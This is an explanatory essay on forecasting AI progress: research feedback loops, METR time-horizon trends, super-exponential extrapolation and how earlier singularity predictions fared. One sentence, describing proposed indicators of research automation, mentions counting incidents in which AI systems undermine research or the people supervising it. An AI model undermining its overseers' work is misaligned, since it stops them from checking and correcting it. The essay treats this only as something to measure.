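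Researchers also need experiments. If thinking and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, doubling the pace of progress through thinking alone takes four times as much thinking, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that it would need to be roughly tenfold after several months.

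That is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Cotra assumes that AI caused the doubling and other reasonable values would give a substantially higher or lower figure. OpenAI's staff, with their implied 1.7, would not be close to the 12-fold gain.

The loop can double the pace of AI progress without becoming self-sustaining. Suppose new staff and chips improve AI by 1%. A loop with a strength of 0.56 adds another 0.56%, then 0.32%, then 0.18% and so on, for a total of 2.3%. If staff and chips keep growing steadily, AI will eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, and then the pace will stop rising. Cunningham's estimate of a loop below the threshold is therefore compatible with the doubling METR found.

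If AI caused the whole acceleration and the pace had already settled, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would imply a loop strength between 0.23 and 0.67. If the pace is still rising, the loop could be stronger, even above 1. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

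In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers each link in the feedback loop separately. He now thinks that greater capability adds much more research labour than he had believed. He gives less weight to what the report implies about experiments. He does rule out the claim that a shortage of experiments is already a severe bottleneck, because extra labour could not then have doubled the pace of progress. Such a shortage could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may work only with larger training runs.

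Davidson also thinks that additional research effort improves AI slightly more than he had assumed, since some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from productive new methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He thinks readers who doubt that AI contributed much to the acceleration should instead raise their estimate of how much research effort improves AI, because something made progress faster. Overall, he considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but far from certain.

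### Narrow and broad capabilities

METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues explain why this restriction matters by distinguishing the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms, which are all the feedback loop requires, from the broad abilities that make AI useful throughout the economy. AI could become very good at optimising code whose speed a computer can measure, while improving much more slowly at work whose quality takes years to judge.

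Better algorithms may still improve broad abilities, but by less and less. If doublings of algorithmic efficiency come twice as often and each adds half as much to broad ability, broad ability keeps growing at its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if data rather than computation limits practical work. Progress would then be very uneven, and AI might solve old problems in mathematics while improving slowly in less self-contained fields.

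Anthropic's index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may show a narrow acceleration more clearly than a broad one. METR lists this as a reason its estimate could be too high. It also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

Naam uses internal company figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate practical ability. By his calculation, agents at OpenAI complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google complete 80% of tasks that take about nine minutes. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths more than 30 times longer. He had to adjust OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools, but the gap is too large for that adjustment to explain.

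A narrow acceleration could become a broad one. A system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far less data, or to keep learning after their release. Either would probably also help with practical work. Cunningham and colleagues consider such spillovers possible but expect a narrow acceleration to come first.

### Growth spurts

Even a narrow acceleration may be temporary if AI helps with only some parts of training a model. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, and no further improvement can raise it above 2. The other process now uses almost all the computation, so progress stalls until AI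 can improve that process too.

Some processes are also close to their limits. If the code that controls a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving that code can at most double the output. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting pattern a growth spurt. The loop's strength can exceed 1 during the spurt and fall below 1 soon afterwards.

They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with inventing new model designs. OpenAI's data only partly fit this. Agents do well at monitoring training runs, but writing code to run finished models was among their worst tasks. A quick test can show whether such code is fast, but the code also has to fit into a large system and keep working there, which may be why agents need help with it.

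A single year of doubled progress could be a growth spurt of this kind. Outsiders could check this only if they knew which algorithms had improved and how much further each could improve, and Anthropic has not published what drives its speed-up.

### What companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. With those figures, researchers could measure the return instead of assuming it is 1. It is harder to measure how research effort responds to AI capability. Ideally, Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others. The feedback loop depends on how much more a better model helps, which they could not reliably derive from existing uplift studies.

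A company could find out how badly a shortage of experiments would hold research back by giving teams random amounts of labour and computation and comparing their progress. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. If doubling both helped far more than either change alone, the two inputs would be complements.

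Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), propose a broader set of indicators because benchmarks do not show how much research companies have automated. The indicators include the share of the research budget spent on computation rather than people, how researchers divide their time, the number of incidents in which AI systems undermine the research or the people supervising it, and progress on safety compared with progress on capabilities. A company could have a weak feedback loop by Cunningham's measure and still be automating research faster than its staff can check the results.

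Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for tracking the feedback loop. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. OpenAI wants governments to require companies to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Without such a rule, each company decides which figures to release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have so far published different ones.

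## Telling a plausible extrapolation from a speculative one

Two forecasters can start from the same measurements and reach dates decades apart because they make different assumptions about what comes next. The least speculative extrapolations continue a measured trend for a short time. A forecaster can also check whether the inputs behind the trend will keep growing, or project a faster trend to account for a measured feedback effect. Relying on a feedback effect that nobody has observed is more speculative, and extending a curve to infinity is the most speculative.

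METR's time horizon is useful for comparing these approaches because forecasters have already extended it in several of these ways. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with a set of 170 tasks. One of the easiest is to pick out the shell script from four files by its name, which takes a person three seconds. One of the hardest is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast, which takes eight hours.

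METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and ran each AI system about eight times on every task. It then fitted a curve showing how each system's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A system's horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that this is different from how long an agent can work unattended.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude Mythos, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

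The table starts from 16 hours and a doubling time of four months and applies four different assumptions. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000.

| Assumption | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks | Horizon after 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 14 months | 28 months | 8 working years |
| Slower growth in computation halves the pace | 27 months | 56 months | 3 working months |
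| A measured feedback doubles the pace | 7 months | 14 months | 8,400 working years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 12 months | 21 months | infinite |

The upward-bending curve reaches month-long tasks only about six weeks before the plain trend does. After 40 months, the plain trend reaches tasks that take eight working years, while the upward-bending curve reaches infinity. Whether the curve bends therefore makes little difference to the forecast date for month-long tasks, but a forecast of a singularity depends almost entirely on it.

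### Continuing the line

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If that trend continued, models would reach month-long tasks in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. Growth in 2024 and early 2025 had been faster, and at that pace the date could be as early as the start of 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend, which was based on seven models. They also suspected that it came partly from training models to carry out long sequences of actions, which might be a one-time gain.

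So far the faster trend has been more accurate. Doubling every 207 days would have raised the horizon from 110 minutes to about six hours in the year or so between o3 and Claude Mythos. It reached at least 16 hours, so the doubling time must have been under four months. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 days with a new one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

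Errors in the doubling time matter much more than errors in the horizon itself. Kwa and colleagues use the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

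The choice of human used for comparison affects the forecast less than one might expect. When METR tested people on issues from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did, so a horizon measured against the maintainers would be much shorter. But even an 18-fold difference is just over four doublings, which take about 28 months at the old rate or about a year at one doubling every 89 days.

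A similar calculation applies to reliability. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), AI systems reach 80% success on a task two doublings after they reach 50%. Two doublings took 14 months on the old trend and would take six months on the 89-day trend. Much real work would demand 95% success, but METR could not measure horizons confidently at that level because doing so would take a far larger set of tasks.

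Extending the line also assumes that each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They compared the estimated difficulty of each task for AI with the time it took people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

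Nobody knows whether tasks that take weeks lie on another flat stretch or a steep one. A month is ten times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably, so the forecast of month-long tasks extends across a range with no reliable measurements.

*The Customer Is the Builder* extends the line further, to year-long tasks, and repeats the calculation with 10,000 random selections of the models. The resulting range reflects uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of tasks. The paper also includes a better check, which fits a line only to older models and compares its predictions with the horizons of later ones. Such a test can show that a trend held for a year or two, but it gives less support to a forecast seven doublings ahead, the distance from 16 hours to a working year.

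### Checking what the trend runs on

Computation has grown along with the time horizon, but its growth may slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the effect of such a slowdown. In the model, the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and researchers improve efficiency through experiments, which also need computation. Since the horizon and computation both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computation would also halve that of the horizon.

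One test compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so the comparison isolates the effect of computation. Over a range of about 10,000-fold, each doubling of computation multiplied the horizon by roughly the same factor, though the growth levelled off somewhat at the top of the range. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks.

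Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which its computation grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% success seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for more distant milestones. If the pace halves at the end of 2028, a milestone due six months later is delayed by six months, and one due four years later is delayed by four years.

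These dates start from the seven-month doubling time. If the horizon instead grew at the faster rate seen since 2024, it would pass more milestones before growth in computation slowed, so the delays would be shorter. The model also assumes that a shortage of researchers, human or artificial, never holds progress back, which rules out an explosion based on software alone. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training computation is evidence against linking progress so tightly to computation, although the company's experiments may have used much more computation than before.

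In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond the next 15 years or so. Computers might well keep improving after 2012, but the law would not be a reason to expect it. To forecast further ahead, a forecaster should consider what is physically feasible and accept a wider range of dates. Physical feasibility shows only what people could build if they wanted to, not when they will build it.

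Bostrom expected the silicon technology of the 1990s to reach its physical limit in about 2007. He did not expect progress to stop, because computing had already moved past several earlier technologies. He listed several ways past the limit, including new materials, many processors working in parallel, and printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

Processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s after rising for decades, so part of the limit arrived roughly on time. Manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip, and in 2007 Intel introduced a new insulating material for its transistors. Extreme ultraviolet printing, which the most advanced chips now depend on, reached mass production only around 2019, more than twenty years after Bostrom listed it. Knowing that these remedies were feasible would have kept a forecaster from wrongly treating 2007 as the end of the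 trend, but it would not have shown when extreme ultraviolet printing would be ready.

A machine with a year-long time horizon is physically feasible, since people complete projects of that length. Whether the time horizon reaches a year on the present timetable depends mostly on the supply of chips, power and money, and on how well better algorithms can make up for a shortage of them.

### Adding a measured feedback

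In its October assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which gives a forecaster some reason to draw a steeper trend line. If the time horizon of leading models also grew twice as fast, they would reach month-long tasks in 7 months instead of 14. METR's wider range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, gives 4.5 to 10 months.

This forecast needs more assumptions than the plain trend. The doubling concerns one company and a different measure, and it may be temporary. Doubling the pace of a four-month trend also counts part of the speed-up twice, because Claude Mythos is one of the models behind both the doubling and the horizon figures.

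If each index point raises research productivity by about 9%, below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration, the feedback loop would raise the pace of progress to a new, steady level. The trend line would be steeper but still straight, and it would curve upwards by itself only if the loop became stronger.

Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once the horizon reached tens of hours. Leading models are now at about that level, so evidence from the next year or two should be much more informative than anything in the original series.

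### Curves that bend upwards

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. This total depends only on the length of the first doubling and how quickly the doubling times shrink. The starting horizon doesn't affect it, so a curve that starts at GPT-2's two seconds reaches infinity on the same day as one that starts at 16 hours. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the total is 80 months, and if the doubling times don't shrink, the horizon never reaches infinity.

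A short series gives a poor estimate of that rate. Over 16 months, a constant four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 16, and the curve with 10% shrinkage multiplies it by 29. With only a handful of new models in that time, this less than twofold difference is hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter.

The whole record since 2019 is more informative, with about 15 doublings from two seconds to 16 hours. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, ending at today's four months, all of them together would have taken about 11.6 years, and a model like GPT-2 would have appeared in 2014. The actual release dates fit much better if each doubling took about 5% less time. They also fit much better with a straight line that became steeper in 2024, and such a line never reaches infinity.

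*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, drew wide attention to this kind of curve. Its timelines model gave considerable weight to a version in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected that this version was bound to reach infinity within a few years, almost regardless of the starting horizon. Eli Lifland, who helped develop the model, accepted some of the criticism and revised it, but still considered an upward bend plausible.

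The group later built the AI Futures Model, which represents the automation of research explicitly instead of relying only on the shape of one curve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version by a METR researcher. An explicit model still needs uncertain inputs, but critics can compare each one with evidence, whereas a shrinkage of 10% per doubling does not correspond to anything a company could measure separately.

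There is a good argument that the horizon must eventually outpace an exponential trend. Suppose an AI system could do any task that skilled people can do, with at least 50% success, however long it takes them. Its horizon would be infinite, because no task would be long enough to push its success rate below 50%. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if anyone ever builds such a system, the long-run trend will have been faster than exponential.

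The argument is sound, but we can't infer a date or the shape of the curve from it. The horizon could double every four months until one new model removed the last obstacle. Later doublings might also be easier, because a two-year project requires few skills beyond those for a one-year project. The data contain one run of easy doublings, the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, but difficulty rises again after it, so such a run doesn't have to continue.

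### How the scale affects the shape

Whether a series seems to accelerate can depend on the units used to measure it. Edward Felten of Princeton CITP used the steady rise of chess ratings to question Good's claim that self-improvement would "unquestionably" cause an explosion. If designing machines resembles chess, he argued, exponentially more intelligent designers would produce only linear gains in design. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after a time T it has risen in proportion to T log T, barely faster than linear.

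Ord objects to such readings because a chess rating is itself a logarithm of the player's underlying strength. Felten's own equation shows how much that matters. Suppose that I is a rating and that S = e^I is the strength behind it. If dI/dt = log I, then:

dS/dt = S × log(log S)

The percentage growth rate of strength S is log(log S), which keeps rising, so S grows faster than any exponential. Measured by log S, the same machines progress almost linearly.

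The quantity does not reach infinity at a finite date on either scale. Switching scales cannot change that, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore considers the test for a singularity more robust than the test for super-exponential growth, which can give different answers for a quantity and its logarithm.

Current measures of AI differ in the same way as strength and rating. A steady gain in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a steady doubling of METR's horizon can describe the same progress. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI system without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. This supports the view that METR's trend is steady, but the exact length of each model's horizon is less certain.

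### Infinite horizons and finite data

The same improvement can reach a maximum on one scale and infinity on another. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of human work that a task involves. If the chance is 1%, the agent's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is about 69 hours. At 0.1% the horizon is about 690 hours, and at zero it is infinite. Measured as reliability per hour, the same improvement is a rise from 99% to 99.9% to 100%.

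Physicists make a similar distinction for black holes. The first mathematical description of one gave an infinite value at its boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

Ord thinks METR's horizon could go to infinity harmlessly. This would happen if a system could do the kinds of tasks in METR's set with perfect reliability at any length, though an infinite 50% horizon only requires it to succeed at half of the tasks of every length. The system might still lack creativity, need far more examples than a person to learn something, or be unable to keep learning on the job. Other systems could be much more capable at the same kinds of work, or do it with much less computation.

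For measures that could in principle rise forever, a limited series of data can neither prove nor exclude a singularity. Whether the measure reaches infinity in finite time depends on how fast it grows at every level it has yet to reach, and there are no data for those levels. Suppose a technology doubles every year until it has grown about a thousandfold, and the growth exponent p then rises from 1 to 2. Its first ten years would look like ordinary exponential growth, but it would reach infinity 17 months later. A technology could equally follow a hyperbola for ten years and level off in the eleventh.

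Ord still treats measured returns as evidence for or against an explosion, but he would also ask whether the returns are rising or falling and how far the generation time can shrink.

A predicted date for infinity is also hard to test in advance. A forecast of month-long tasks in 2027 could be proved wrong within a year, if somebody builds tasks long enough to check it. Nguyen and Fithian think METR's task set would be hard to extend beyond its current maximum of about 30 hours.

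### How earlier dates turned out

Bostrom's hardware forecast did well. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, and he estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The leading machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2005 and the upper one in 2018, though the second date fell after the 15 years for which he had trusted the trend.

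His account of the software was less accurate. He expected researchers to copy the brain's learning rules and wrote that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train language models with many billions of adjustable numbers. He also predicted superintelligence within the first third of this century, and that period has not ended.

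Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity assumes that computing power per dollar will grow much faster than the recent trend. As AI Impacts reconstructs the argument, $1,000 would buy 10^17 computations a second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That is a billionfold improvement in about 13 years, or a doubling every five months. At the recent rate of 49% a year, the improvement over 13 years would be less than 200-fold.

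Even Kurzweil's first figure now looks early. Nvidia's H100, which cost around $30,000 in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13. Reaching 10^17 requires a 3,000-fold improvement, which takes 20 years at 49% a year. AI Impacts also finds no clear reason for the singularity to come when a year's new hardware is a billion times as powerful as all human brains together, rather than when it first matches them. Kurzweil's forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 has held up better. Language models already convince judges in short conversations that they are human, though longer tests are harder.

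Vinge's window for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence runs until 2030, so his prediction has not failed yet. He said that if hardware levelled off in the early 2000s, it would be a sign that machine intelligence was impossible, but hardware did not level off then. Solomonoff was too cautious about falling hardware prices, but he was right to treat the lack of a theory of problem solving as the main obstacle.

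Hardware mostly improved as fast as these forecasts predicted, or faster. The forecasts were weakest where they inferred a level of intelligence from an amount of computation. Von Foerster's date for infinite population failed differently, because the feedback behind the curve stopped working. METR's horizon improves on the older forecasts by measuring what AI systems do instead of how fast their hardware runs. A forecaster still has to judge how success on well-defined software tasks carries over to research, where goals are often vague and nobody can score the result automatically. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate.

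### Current probabilities

Published probabilities often refer to different events. In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. METR later estimated a speedup of about twofold, possibly threefold, at Anthropic. That makes both figures look low, though the estimate covers one company and only well-specified tasks.

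The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement. His forecast covers automation, not the speed of progress, which need not keep accelerating afterward. Eth and Davidson put the chance of continued acceleration at 30% to 60%, conditional on full automation of AI research. Someone who accepted both estimates would see an 18% to 36% chance that automation happens by the end of 2028 and leads to continued acceleration.

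In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI progress. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is close to what METR's trend would give if it continued, since a 16-hour horizon in April 2026, doubling every four months, would reach half a working year in April 2028. The forecast depends on that pace continuing and on the trend in METR's software tasks also applying to research.

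*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The survey's definition of artificial general intelligence requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

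The different definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. AI could automate its own development well before it mastered every profession, especially if its narrow abilities grew much faster than its broad ones. But if machines were building better successors without human help in 2028, it would be surprising if they needed another two decades to outperform professionals at desk work. Clark and the institute's median expert probably also disagree about how fast AI will progress.
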